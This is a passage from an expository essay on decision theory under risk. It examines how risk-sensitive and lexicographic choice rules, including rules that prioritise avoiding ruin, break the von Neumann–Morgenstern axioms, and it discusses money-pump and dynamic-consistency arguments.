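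In the table, α is one half. The worst half of the 65% gamble consists of a 35% chance of nothing and a 15% chance of £20, which average £6. When the gamble is mixed with an even chance of £100, that prize fills the better half. The worst half is then the whole original gamble, and its average of £13 beats £10. Adding the chance of £100 therefore changes the rule's treatment of the gamble from risk-averse to risk-neutral.

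The rule fails even betweenness, the weaker condition that the growth-per-day rule satisfies. It values a 75% chance of £20 at £10, the same as a sure £10, but it values an even chance of getting either at only £7.50. Tilmann Gneiting showed that this failure has a practical consequence, which *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) discusses. If a bank forecasts its expected shortfall, no method of scoring the forecast against the actual results gives the correct figure the best average score.

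### A reference point that moves

Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, place the entropic rule, mean–variance and expected shortfall in a single family. They write it for losses. For gains, the value of X is the maximum over m of

m + E[v(X − m)],

where v is a concave function. We can think of m as a sum the agent counts on, and of v as its valuation of any surplus or shortfall. Mean–variance has v(x) = x − κx², and the best m is the gamble's mean. For expected shortfall, v counts each pound of shortfall 1/α times and ignores any surplus.

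If m stayed fixed, this would be expected utility. But the best m depends on the gamble, and mixing in a £100 prize changes it, just as the price of a day changed when the growth-per-day rule compared new options. For exponential utility, changing m only multiplies e^(−γx) by a constant, so the ranking stays the same. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that, among the members of the family that respect dominance, only the entropic rule and the plain average satisfy independence for fair-coin mixtures.

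Tossing a coin is never an improvement under any member of the family, so the family can't account for the parent with one concert ticket. Suppose two insurers must take on two contracts. One has no losses, and the other will lose 0, 1 or 2 million with equal chances. If risk is the average loss in the worst half of cases, the contracts have risks of 0 and 1.67 million. If a fair coin decides who gets which contract, each insurer faces a risk of 1 million, and the total rises from 1.67 to 2 million. The rise disappears if they agree beforehand that whoever gets the loss-free contract will pay the other half a million. Blier-Wong and colleagues make the existence of such a payment an axiom, and show that it defines the family when combined with risk aversion and the requirement that a sure sum is worth its amount.

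### Rank-dependent utility

John Quiggin's rule, from 1982, weights an outcome by its rank as well as its probability. List the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. The agent is certain to get at least x₁, so the value starts from u(x₁) and adds each possible improvement:

u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where pᵢ is the chance of getting xᵢ or better. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives improvements less weight than their probability and is cautious even if u is linear. The average of the worst half is also a rule of this kind, with linear u and an r that stays at zero up to p = ½ and then rises steadily to 1.

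Green and Jullien (1988), in *Ordinal Independence in Non-Linear Utility Theory*, state the part of independence that remains. If two gambles have the same upper or lower tail, replacing that tail with another in the same position doesn't change which gamble is better. In the table's last row, both mixtures have an even chance of £100 as their top prize. If the £100 becomes £1,000, the values rise to 257.5 and 258.6, and the mixture with the gamble stays ahead by the same margin. If it becomes £0, they fall to 2.5 and 2.1, and the mixture with the sure £10 moves ahead. Moving the shared prize from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the weights on the other prizes. The rule can allow the usual Allais choices for the same reason.

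Menahem Yaari's 1987 version has linear utility and satisfies a different condition, about averaging payoffs rather than probabilities. *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025) explains that if two equally good gambles rise and fall together, they remain equally good after each is averaged with a third that rises and falls with them, because the third can't hedge either one.

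### Is it rational to give the worst case extra weight?

Most economists treat these rules as descriptions of how people choose. The philosopher Lara Buchak defended one as a standard of rationality in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her risk-weighted expected utility uses the formula above, with the agent's own beliefs as the probabilities. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) describes r as a measure of attitude to risk, so two agents who agree about every probability and utility can still value a gamble differently. Buchak argues that utilities and probabilities don't determine how much a good chance of doing well should make up for a chance of doing badly, and that more than one answer is rational.

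Okasha traces to Allais the idea that aversion to risk is distinct from the declining value of extra goods, and retells a story of Bengt Hansson's that supports it. A professional gambler prefers one copy of a book to an even chance of three copies or none. An economist calls him risk-averse, but he objects that he loves risk and has no use for a second copy. Expected utility theory represents both motives, aversion to risk and having less use for extra copies, by the same concave curve, while Buchak's theory represents them separately. The orthodox reply is that utility only represents choices.

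The main objection to Buchak is von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument for independence, that an agent never gets two of a lottery's prizes together. Buchak can answer that the agent, like the parent, cares about how chances are spread. The reason for caring is clearer in the parent's case, because each child has a claim to a chance.

Another difficulty is that an agent may refuse a single bet but accept many of them together. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) works through an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, the same bet that Samuelson offered his colleague. With linear utility and r(p) = p², the bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25, so the agent refuses it. But a hundred such tosses together are worth about $4,150 to the same agent, so it accepts them. Samuelson's colleague gave the same answers, and Samuelson's theorem doesn't rule them out here because it assumes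 independence, which this agent's rule violates.

That also means a toss worth −$25 on its own is worth about +$46 to an agent already committed to ninety-nine others, so it may not be a point in the theory's favour. Most people carry many unrelated risks, from their health to their house, so whether they should refuse the toss depends on how many of these they count. Cominetti and Torrico prove that, among rank-dependent rules, only the entropic ones and the plain average always rank two gambles the same way when an independent risk is added to both.

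### Caring when uncertainty is resolved

David Kreps and Evan Porteus proposed a different departure in 1978. Their agent satisfies independence at each date but doesn't reduce compound lotteries, so it may care whether it learns the result of a gamble early or late. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed a version in 1989 that is now common in finance. In a simple form, the value at date t is

Vₜ = [cₜ^ρ + βmₜ^ρ]^(1/ρ), with mₜ = (E[Vₜ₊₁^α])^(1/α).

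Here cₜ is spending at date t, β discounts the future, and mₜ is the sure future value that is as good as the uncertain one. α sets the attitude to risk, and ρ sets the willingness to shift spending between dates. Standard expected utility, which adds up utility over time, uses one number for both.

Suppose an agent will spend £20,000 this year, and a fair coin toss determines whether it spends £5,000 or £80,000 next year. Let β and ρ be 1, so that spending adds up across the years, and let α approach zero, so that mₜ is a geometric mean. If the toss happens next year, next year's uncertain spending is worth √(5,000 × 80,000), or £20,000, and the total value is £40,000. If the toss happens now, the two-year total is either £25,000 or £100,000, and the geometric mean of these is £50,000.

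Each amount has the same probability in both cases, and the agent can't change its spending in response to the news. It would still give up a fifth of its spending in both years to have the coin tossed now. When α equals ρ, the two cases have the same value and the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. A fifth of all spending is a lot to pay for news the agent can't use, though someone who hates waiting for exam results may find a preference for early news reasonable.

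### From expected wealth to caution

The entropic rule fits growth if we apply it to the logarithm of the gross return R instead of to money. With θ in place of −γ, a gamble's value is

(1/θ) log E[R^θ].

The table gives this value for the coin toss that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6.

| θ | Value of the toss | Utility of wealth W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.049 | W |
| ½ | −0.001 | √W |
| → 0 | −0.053 | log W |
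| −1 | −0.154 | −1/W (Harriet) |
| → −∞ | −0.511 | none: only the worst factor counts |

At θ = 1 the value is the growth rate of expected wealth, and as θ goes to zero the rule becomes the expected-log rule. Every rule in the family with a finite θ maximises expected utility with a power or logarithmic utility function, so it satisfies all four axioms. Cherubini's correction for random market time also belongs to the family, with a negative θ.

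The logarithms of returns add up over independent rounds, so the theorem of Mu and colleagues applies. Any measure of growth that respects dominance and adds up over independent rounds is a member of this family or a weighted average of members. Independence rules out the averages, and continuity rules out the two extremes. The remaining measures differ only in a single number, θ, and none of these conditions is a reason to prefer the expected-log rule's θ = 0 to Harriet's θ = −1.

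The number also determines how to bet. Arcos and colleagues find that a gambler who spreads all their wealth over the possible results should bet shares proportional to P^η × Q^(1−η), where P is a result's true probability and Q is the probability implied by the odds. For a member of the family, η is 1/(1 − θ). Kelly's gambler, whose wire is right 60% of the time at even odds, has η = 1 and splits his wealth 60 to 40, which amounts to staking 20%. With η = ½, Harriet would split hers about 55 to 45, which amounts to staking about 10%.

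### Tilted probabilities

A formula due to Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan gives another way to read these values. For any function f of the outcome,

log E_p[e^f] = max over q of {E_q[f] − D(q‖p)},

where p is the true distribution and q any other. The relative entropy D(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p) measures how far q is from p.

Steiner and colleagues explain the formula through growth. If f is log R, the left-hand side is the growth rate of expected wealth. In long runs of the coin toss with a share q of heads, wealth grows at E_q[log R] a round, while the probability of such runs shrinks at D(q‖p). Their contribution to expected wealth grows at the difference between the two rates, and in the long run the share with the largest difference outweighs all the others. For this toss that share is 5/7, where wealth grows at 0.144 and probability shrinks at 0.095, a difference of 0.049. Over a hundred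 rounds, expected wealth therefore depends mainly on runs with about 71 heads, although the chance of at least that many is only about one in 62,000.

When θ is negative, dividing by it turns the maximum into a minimum:

(1/θ) log E_p[R^θ] = min over q of {E_q[log R] + D(q‖p)/|θ|}.

Harriet therefore values the toss as a pessimistic Kelly bettor would. For each possible chance of heads, this bettor takes the expected log growth and adds a penalty for departing from one half, then uses the lowest total. That total is −0.154, at a 2/7 chance of heads, where expected log growth is −0.249 and the penalty is 0.095.

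Robust control has this structure. It looks for decisions that work tolerably well even if the decision-maker's model is somewhat wrong. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into economics with multiplier preferences, in which a multiplier sets the size of the penalty. Robust control could also explain why someone stakes less than the Kelly fraction. Harriet stakes about 12.5% of her wealth on each toss, as a Kelly bettor would if the chance of heads were 47.2% instead of 50%. Nobody could tell from choices about this coin alone whether a bettor dislikes risk as Harriet does or has logarithmic utility and distrusts the coin.

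Bets with known and unknown odds can distinguish them. Steiner and colleagues note that Tomasz Strzalecki, who gave axioms for multiplier preferences, found these preferences equivalent to expected utility when all the odds are unknown, but not when some are known. A bettor who distrusts only the unknown odds would choose red in Ellsberg's urn, as most people do, while Harriet would be indifferent between red and black.

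Expected shortfall and mean–variance also amount to tilting the probabilities. Expected shortfall over the worst half doubles the probabilities in that half and sets the rest to zero. Mean–variance multiplies each outcome's probability by 1 − 2κ(x − μ), a factor that is negative for outcomes far above the mean μ. This is why a chance of £100 could count against a gamble.

When the penalty is relative entropy, the tilted probability of an outcome is proportional to its true probability times R^θ. The tilt between heads and tails in the coin toss therefore depends only on 1.5 and 0.6, whatever else the gamble contains. The other two rules tilt an outcome according to where it lies relative to a cutoff or a mean, and mixing in another prize changes both the cutoff and the mean.

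## What happens when continuity is given up?

Most risk-sensitive rules trade safety for gain at some rate, so a small enough chance of disaster is worth taking if the rest of the gamble is good enough. The continuity axiom guarantees that such a rate exists. A lexicographic rule has none, because it uses its second criterion only to break ties on the first, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

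### An ordered list of utilities

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed what the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms imply without continuity. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, state the result for finitely many outcomes. A ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive and satisfies independence if and only if it can be represented by an ordered list of utility functions u₁, u₂, …, u_K. The lottery with the higher expected u₁ is better. If two lotteries tie on u₁, the one with the higher expected u₂ is better, and so on. This is lexicographic expected utility, and ordinary expected utility is the case where the list has one entry.

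John Chipman used two utilities, in order of priority, to describe an investor who fears bankruptcy. The first is 0 for ruin and 1 for everything else, and the second is the investor's wealth. The investor minimises the chance of ruin, and maximises expected wealth only among options with the same chance of ruin.

The proof of the original theorem used continuity to give every outcome an indifference probability. Chipman's investor has no such probability for an outcome between ruin and the best outcome, because any chance of ruin makes a gamble worse than getting that outcome for certain.

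Blume and colleagues sketch a proof that constructs the list of utilities. Each lottery is a point whose coordinates are its probabilities, and an arrow runs from B to A whenever A is better than B. Independence implies that adding two of these arrows, or stretching one, gives another direction of improvement. A standard theorem of geometry then gives a function u₁ whose expected value never falls along any arrow and rises along at least one. If it rises along all of them, u₁ represents the ranking by itself. Otherwise, some improvements leave the expected value of u₁ unchanged, and repeating the step for those gives u₂. Each step removes at least one dimension, so a list for n outcomes needs at most n − 1 utilities.

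Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives Hausner's theorem by comparing improvements. For Chipman's investor, any chance, however small, of turning ruin into survival outweighs a near-certain chance of turning £1,000 into £2,000, so the two improvements belong to different levels. Sorting all improvements this way produces the hierarchy. Fishburn's 1974 survey, *Lexicographic Orders, Utilities and Decision Rules*, also covers lexicographic choice without uncertainty.

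In *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) extend the theorem to infinitely many outcomes, where the list may be infinite, and to incomplete rankings, which need a set of lists. They think independence is the essence of expected utility and continuity has mostly been a mathematical convenience. They support this with an example much like the gamble between £10 and death.

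They also have a less familiar argument, which concerns two forms of continuity. The first requires that if A is better than B, A mixed with a small enough chance of anything else is still better than B. The second requires that if B is better than C mixed with any positive share of A, however small, B is at least as good as C itself. Both seem to express the same idea, but together with independence they imply completeness. Anyone who, like Aumann, thinks rational preferences can be incomplete must therefore reject one of them.

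### Events that are infinitely unlikely

A lexicographic agent can also have a single utility function and a ranked list of probability distributions. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a die that might land on an edge. The agent's first distribution gives each face a probability of 1/6. The second, which it uses only to break ties, gives each of the twelve edges a probability of 1/12.

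Suppose the agent cares only about expected money. One bet pays $v if the die lands on face 1, and another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. The agent takes the first bet if v is above 1 and the second if v is below 1. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie on the first distribution, and the agent takes the second because it also pays if the die lands on an edge. No value of v makes the two bets equally good, so continuity fails.

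These ranked beliefs let the agent treat an event as negligible without ignoring it. An expected-utility maximiser who gives the edges zero probability is indifferent between a bet on face 2 and a bet on face 2 or any edge, although the second bet wins whenever the first does and also wins if the die lands on an edge. The lexicographic agent prefers the second bet. The agent also knows what to believe if the die lands on an edge, which is useful in game theory, where a player must plan for moves that nobody expects.

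### Ruin under the expected-log rule

If we drop the expected-log rule's restriction to positive returns, every lottery with any chance of ruin scores minus infinity. Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* compares two gambles that each either double a population or drive it extinct. The chance of extinction is 1% in one and 99% in the other, but both have a geometric mean of zero, so the rule is indifferent between them.

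Continuity fails here because a gamble between doubling and ruin is worse than no change, however small the chance of ruin. Independence fails too. Doubling is better than no change, but if each has an even chance of being replaced by ruin, both of the resulting gambles score minus infinity and tie.

Harwood's repair is to replace ruin with a small fraction ε of current wealth and then let ε shrink to zero. If lottery A has a chance p of ruin, its score is

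p log ε + Σ A(x) log x,

where the sum runs over the outcomes that avoid ruin. As ε shrinks, log ε falls without limit, so any difference in p eventually outweighs everything else. If two lotteries have the same p, the first term cancels and the sum decides. The repaired rule therefore minimises the chance of ruin first and maximises expected log second.

This is lexicographic expected utility, with u₁ equal to −1 for ruin and 0 otherwise, and u₂ equal to the logarithm. The value of u₂ for ruin can be any finite number, because it matters only when the chances of ruin are equal. Independence now holds. In the example above, both mixtures have a 50% chance of ruin, and the one with doubling is preferred because its expected u₂ is higher by 0.347. Continuity holds among lotteries that avoid ruin but fails once ruin is possible. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* proves a representation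 theorem for preferences of this kind, which are continuous on only part of the set of lotteries.

### The price of putting ruin first

Under the repaired rule, a one-in-a-trillion difference in the chance of ruin outweighs any amount of growth. Harwood compares the certain loss of 99.9% of a population with a gamble that has a 1 in 10^100,000 chance of extinction and otherwise makes the population as large as anyone likes. The rule ranks the certain loss higher. With money, someone following it would give up 99.9% of their wealth to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing all of it. They aren't vulnerable to an ordinary money pump, but they will almost certainly end up poorer.

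The second criterion, the expected logarithm, matters only when the chances of ruin are exactly equal. Estimates of real risks hardly ever match exactly, so in practice a rule that was meant to grow wealth would almost always just minimise the chance of ruin.

Appealing to the long run doesn't justify this priority. A risk of ruin repeated forever ends in ruin with probability 1, but a 1% risk takes 69 rounds to reach a 50% chance of ruin, while a one-in-a-trillion risk takes about 693 billion. Over an infinite horizon, the two are equally likely to end in ruin, which gives no reason to prefer the smaller risk, even though it is negligible over a lifetime.

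The priority also depends on what the agent counts as its wealth. In another of Harwood's examples, a thousand people face death, and the agent can either save one of them for certain or take a 1% chance of saving them all. Each person's chance of survival is 0.1% under the first option and 1% under the second. The geometric mean of the number saved is 1 for the first option and 0 for the second, so the rule favours saving one person. But if we also count a million people elsewhere who are in no danger, the geometric means become 1,000,001 and about 1,000,010, and the gamble ranks higher. Similarly, a bettor who counts future wages as wealth can lose every pound in the bank without being ruined, and then the ordinary expected-log rule applies.

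Another way out is to give ruin a finite penalty. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, considers investors who care only about expected wealth and the chance of falling below a survival level s. Markowitz had proved that if such an investor satisfies the axioms, they maximise

E[W] + c × Pr(W < s)

for some constant c, which is negative for anyone who wants to avoid ruin. The investor's utility drops suddenly at s, but this doesn't violate the continuity axiom, which is about small changes in probability and not small changes in money.

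An expected-log bettor can do the same by treating ruin as a fall to, say, a millionth of current wealth, which has a logarithm of −13.8. This bettor would accept a gamble to double their wealth if the chance of ruin were below about 4.8%, and a one-in-a-trillion risk would barely affect the decision. All four axioms hold, but the choice of a millionth has no basis in the growth argument.

### Caps and tolerances

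Many people would rather not decide how much growth would make up for a given chance of ruin, but they don't want to give avoiding ruin absolute priority either. One compromise is to cap the chance of ruin at 1% and maximise growth among the options that meet the cap. Any option within the cap then beats any option above it. In the table, growth is the expected logarithm in hundredths, and ruin contributes nothing to it.

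| Option | Chance of ruin | Growth | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8% | 6 | No |
| B | 0.5% | 3 | Yes |
| C (safe) | 0% | 1 | Yes |
| Even chance of A or C | 0.9% | 3.5 | Yes |
| Even chance of B or C | 0.25% | 2 | Yes |

B ranks above A because A exceeds the cap. When each is mixed half-and-half with C, both mixtures meet the cap, and the one containing A ranks higher because it has higher growth. This reversal violates independence.

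Arzac notes that a fixed cap also violates continuity. B is better than C, and C is better than A. A mixture of B and A is better than C if it meets the cap and worse if it doesn't, so no mixture is exactly as good as C.

The capped rule is lexicographic too, since it ranks options first by whether they meet the cap and then by growth. Hausner's theorem doesn't apply to it because the first criterion isn't the expected value of anything. Itzhak Gilboa proposed a rule in 1986 whose first criterion isn't an expected value either, and it permits the usual Allais choices. It compares the worst possible outcomes first. In the first Allais choice, only the safe option guarantees a million, so it wins. In the second, both options might pay nothing, so the choice depends on a further criterion, which takes expected utility into account and can favour the chance of 5 million.

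A cap on the chance of ruin becomes a problem when risks accumulate. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that moral theories with absolute priorities may become irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical once probabilities are involved. In the paradoxical cases, each of two actions is permissible but doing both is not. For example, a 1% cap permits either of two independent bets that each have a 0.6% chance of ruin, but forbids taking both, because together they have a chance of about 1.2%.

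Information can also reduce growth under a cap on the chance of ruin. Suppose a project has a 0.8% chance of ruin, which the cap allows. A free test has a 10% chance of showing that the risk is really 8%, and a 90% chance of showing that there is none. An investor who takes the test must abandon the project if the risk is 8%, and so loses a tenth of the expected growth. This eliminates the risk of ruin, but reducing a risk that was already acceptable has no value under the capped rule. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) contains an example in which partial information has a negative value under such a constraint, and perfect information is worth even less.

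Another compromise is to ignore small differences in the chance of ruin. Suppose an agent chooses the option with the lower chance of ruin, unless the chances differ by one percentage point or less, in which case it chooses the option with higher growth. It has three options, with ruin chances of 1.0%, 1.6% and 2.2% and growth of 2, 3 and 4. It prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because in each pair the risks differ by only 0.6 points and the riskier option grows faster. But it prefers the first to the third, because their risks differ by 1.2 points. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

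Sorting risks into fixed bands would make the agent's preferences transitive, but they would violate independence. If the agent rounds each risk down to a whole percentage, the three options' risks become 1%, 1% and 2%, and the second option is best. But if each option has a three-quarters chance of being replaced by a safe one, the risks before rounding are 0.25%, 0.4% and 0.55%. These all round down to zero, so the mixture with the third option is best.

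Hausner's theorem explains why these compromises keep failing. Suppose a ranking depends only on the chance of ruin and on growth, and satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. The first utility in its list must then be a fixed weighted sum of the two. If both weights are nonzero, the same increase in growth always offsets a given increase in the chance of ruin, as in Arzac's formula. If one weight is zero, the other quantity has absolute priority. Later utilities on the list can only break ties, so they cannot produce an intermediate rule.

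### Prizes without limit

The logarithm is also unbounded above, which causes a similar problem with very large prizes. The original St. Petersburg gamble, whose prizes double at each step, has a finite expected logarithm. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that prizes that grow fast enough make it infinite. Let G be a gamble that pays e², e⁴, e⁸, e¹⁶ pounds and so on (about £7, £55, £2,981 and £8.9 million), with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. For someone with no other wealth, each prize adds exactly 1 to the expected logarithm, so the total is infinite.

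An infinite score breaks the same axioms as a score of minus infinity. G is better than £20, which is better than £10, but every mixture of G and £10 has an infinite score, so none is exactly as good as £20. An even chance of G or £20 ties with an even chance of G or £10, which violates independence. A gamble with a 1% chance of ruin and a 99% chance of G has no score at all, because minus infinity plus infinity is undefined. A reader of the essay *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* made the more general point that no agent can put avoiding some outcomes above everything else and also put achieving others above everything else, because a single lottery could contain both.

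| Utility of wealth W | At ruin | As W grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| √W | 0 | rises without limit |
| log W | −∞ | rises without limit |
| −1/W (Harriet) | −∞ | approaches 0 |
| W/(1 + W) | 0 | approaches 1 |

Unlike the power utilities, the logarithm is unbounded both above and below. Harriet would value G at about £14, but she has the same difficulty with ruin as the expected-log bettor.

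### Infinite mixtures

The four axioms cover mixtures of two lotteries and, applied repeatedly, mixtures of any finite number. G has infinitely many prizes, so it falls outside the original theorem. A natural extension of independence covers infinite mixtures. If A₁ is at least as good as B₁, A₂ is at least as good as B₂, and so on, then a mixture of all the As is at least as good as a mixture of all the Bs with the same probabilities. If some A with positive probability is also strictly better than its counterpart, the mixture of As is strictly better.

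With this axiom, unbounded utility leads to a contradiction. We can show this with G in two steps.

First, G is better than any of its prizes. Replacing every prize after the nth with the smallest one, £7, makes the gamble worse, by the extended axiom. The new gamble has finitely many prizes, so the ordinary theorem applies, and its expected logarithm is just above n. For a large enough n, the new gamble is better than any given prize, so G is too.

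Second, we replace each of G's prizes with a fresh ticket for G. Each ticket is better than the prize it replaces, so the extended axiom implies that the new gamble is better than G. But the new gamble always pays a ticket for G, so it has the same final probabilities as G. By reduction of compound lotteries, it is the same gamble as G, so G would have to be better than itself.

The same construction rules out any utility function without an upper limit, since we can always find prizes with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Using utilities of −2, −4, −8 and so on rules out functions without a lower limit. According to another reader of the essay, Russell and Isaacs (2021) showed that the extended axiom requires utility to be bounded in a sense, though it can still be lexicographic. But a rule that puts avoiding ruin first and the logarithm second is still ruled out, because none of G's prizes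 is ruinous and the choice therefore depends on the logarithm, which is unbounded.

### What defenders of unbounded utility reply

Menger argued that someone with logarithmic utility would pay any price for a gamble like G. Peters and Gell-Mann reject this because paying more than one's wealth plus the smallest prize risks bankruptcy, where logarithmic utility is minus infinity. They are right, but this limit on the price is very high. Someone with £100 would still pay £107 for G, although half the time this would leave them with 39 pence.

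Their better reply is that real wealth is finite, so nobody could offer G. If the largest possible prize is e³² pounds, about £79 trillion, and G pays that whenever it would have paid more, then G is worth about £403 to someone with no other wealth. Squaring the largest prize raises the value only to about £1,097, so the infinite value has little bearing on practical betting. But limiting wealth also limits the utilities an agent can reach, so those who give this reply accept an upper bound in practice while leaving it out of the formula. The reply is less convincing when the prizes have no obvious maximum, such as years of life.

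A defender of the expected-log rule could instead reject the extended axiom and consider only lotteries with a finite expected logarithm. Mixing two such lotteries always gives another, so the rule satisfies all four original axioms on this set. The restriction is hard to justify, however, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument for independence applies just as well to a lottery with infinitely many prizes.

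Harwood shows that even an agent with bounded utility will accept an almost certain loss for a tiny chance of a large gain if its utility starts low enough. For example, a bet might carry a 1% chance of a prize and a 99% chance of losing half one's wealth. An agent with wealth W = 0.01 and utility W/(1 + W) accepts if the prize multiplies its wealth by 100. An agent with logarithmic utility accepts only if the prize multiplies its wealth by more than 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

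## Can an agent that breaks an axiom be exploited?

A single unusual choice need not leave an agent worse off by its own standards. The main argument against breaking the axioms is that doing so can lead to losses over a sequence of choices. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs money pumps against violations of each axiom. He requires the agent to know every offer in advance, because losing to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality.

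### The Allais choices in two stages

Suppose the draw in the second Allais choice happens in two steps. The agent first learns whether its ticket is one of the 89 that pay nothing under either option. If it isn't, the agent can still choose between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of 5 million.

Before the draw, an agent with the usual Allais preferences would rather have a 10% chance of £5 million than an 11% chance of £1 million, so the plan it judges best is to take the gamble if its ticket is among the last eleven. But suppose that, once it learns its ticket is among them, it prefers the sure £1 million. An exploiter can then charge it for two swaps. The agent starts with the safe option and pays £1,000 to swap it for the risky one. If its ticket is among the last eleven, it pays another £1,000 to swap back and ends up with the £1 million it would have had anyway, less £2,000. Otherwise,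 it wins nothing and has lost £1,000.

Some agents with Allais preferences would still want the gamble with eleven tickets left. They have the same problem in the first Allais choice, where the other 89 tickets pay a million. They prefer the safe option before the draw, but will pay to exchange it for the gamble once only the eleven tickets remain. One example is a rank-dependent agent that squares probabilities and for which 5 million has twice the utility of 1 million. If a million has utility 1, this agent values the risky option at 0.99 before the draw, just below the sure million, but values the gamble on the last eleven tickets at 1.65.

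### Hammond's theorem

An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plan it judged best at the start. It is forward-looking if each choice depends only on what can still happen, a property that the literature on decision trees calls consequentialism. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, showed that an agent with both properties must satisfy independence.

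Suppose an agent prefers A to B. With probability 1 − p it receives C, and otherwise it chooses between A and B. If it is forward-looking, it will choose A when offered the choice, whatever C was. If it is dynamically consistent, choosing A was also its best plan at the start, so it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C.

Hammond restates the premises in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, dividing them slightly differently. The agent must have some way of acting in every finite decision tree whose chance events all have positive probability. It must act in any part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole tree. Finally, the results of its behaviour must depend only on which lotteries the tree makes available. The philosopher Edward McClennen highlights this last premise in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), quoting Hammond's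 remark that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant". The premises imply a complete and transitive ranking as well as independence. They don't imply continuity, which Hammond adds separately, so an agent with lexicographic expected utility can satisfy them all.

A later version of the argument, in Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), replaces consistency with the avoidance of regret, meaning regret over a foreseeable mistake rather than disappointment at bad luck. Hammond illustrates this with Savage's story of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio because the new price, $2,228.41, looks much the same. He then realises that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid such mistakes in every finite decision tree if and only if its preferences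 are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a version of independence for events without given probabilities.

Completeness in this result follows directly from a definition and an assumption. Hammond counts one option as at least as good as another if choosing it from the pair isn't regrettable, and assumes that every choice includes at least one option that isn't. Someone who can't compare curing cancer with eradicating poverty, and could choose either without regret, therefore counts as indifferent between them. The theorem supports independence more substantially, but only for someone who accepts forward-looking choice. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports the economist Mark Machina's objection that this premise is a version, spread out over time, of the "very separability" that critics of expected utility reject. Under Hammond's theorem, an agent that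 breaks independence must give up at least one of the premises, but can choose which.

### Foreseeing the reversal

The agent that paid twice in the Allais tree was naive: it chose the best plan without considering whether it would follow through. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It would refuse the first swap because it knows it would later swap back.

*On The Independence Axiom* originally presented sophisticated choice as a way to break independence safely. The essay now includes a correction, because the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that a sophisticated agent may still pay for something it could have kept for free. The rank-dependent agent with linear utility can end up doing this because it prefers £10 to a 65% chance of £20, but reverses that preference when each option is mixed with an even chance of £100.

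Suppose this agent already holds the mixture with the gamble. If the £100 doesn't come up, an exploiter will offer to exchange the gamble for £10. The agent foresees that it would accept, so its holding is in effect the mixture with the £10, worth 32.5. The exploiter offers not to propose the exchange if the agent pays £1 now. The agent pays, because the mixture with the gamble is worth 32.6 to it even after the fee. When it paid, it knew it could have kept that mixture for nothing by refusing the later exchange.

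Gustafsson has another money pump for the Allais choices, which works whatever the agent would prefer with eleven tickets left. A fair coin decides which lottery the agent holds. Heads gives it the safe option from the second Allais choice, and tails gives it the risky option from the first. After the toss, the exploiter will offer to swap the agent's lottery for the other option in the same choice if the agent pays £1,000. The agent would accept, because it prefers the other option in both cases.

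| | Chance of 5 million | Chance of 1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchanges | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| After the exchanges | 5% | 50% | 45% |

Before the toss, the exchanges would leave the agent's prospects unchanged except that it would be £1,000 poorer. It will therefore pay £500 in advance to avoid them, although it could have refused them for free. Gustafsson uses the same construction to argue against the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn.

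One reader of the essay proposed a money pump that would take unlimited sums from a sophisticated agent by repeatedly changing the reward for a decision it had yet to make. Another reader answered that the agent would have to be wrong about the next offer every time, which can ruin any agent, including an expected-utility maximiser.

### Sticking to the plan

A resolute agent, in McClennen's sense, picks the plan that is best at the start and then carries it out. If it holds the gamble and doesn't win the £100, it refuses the £10, so it has no reason to pay the exploiter to go away. It is dynamically consistent but not forward-looking, because it turns down an exchange it would accept if it had never had a chance of £100.

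The parent with one concert ticket shows why this can be attractive. Suppose the parent tosses a coin and the son wins. A forward-looking parent now faces the original choice again and would rather toss the coin again than hand over the ticket, so the tossing never ends. A resolute parent accepts the result and gives the son the ticket.

Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all. In the simplest, the agent refuses the £10 even though, all things considered, it prefers to take it. He calls this irrational, since the agent's preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about. The fact that the plan was worth adopting doesn't justify the refusal, because the agent is no longer choosing whether to adopt it.

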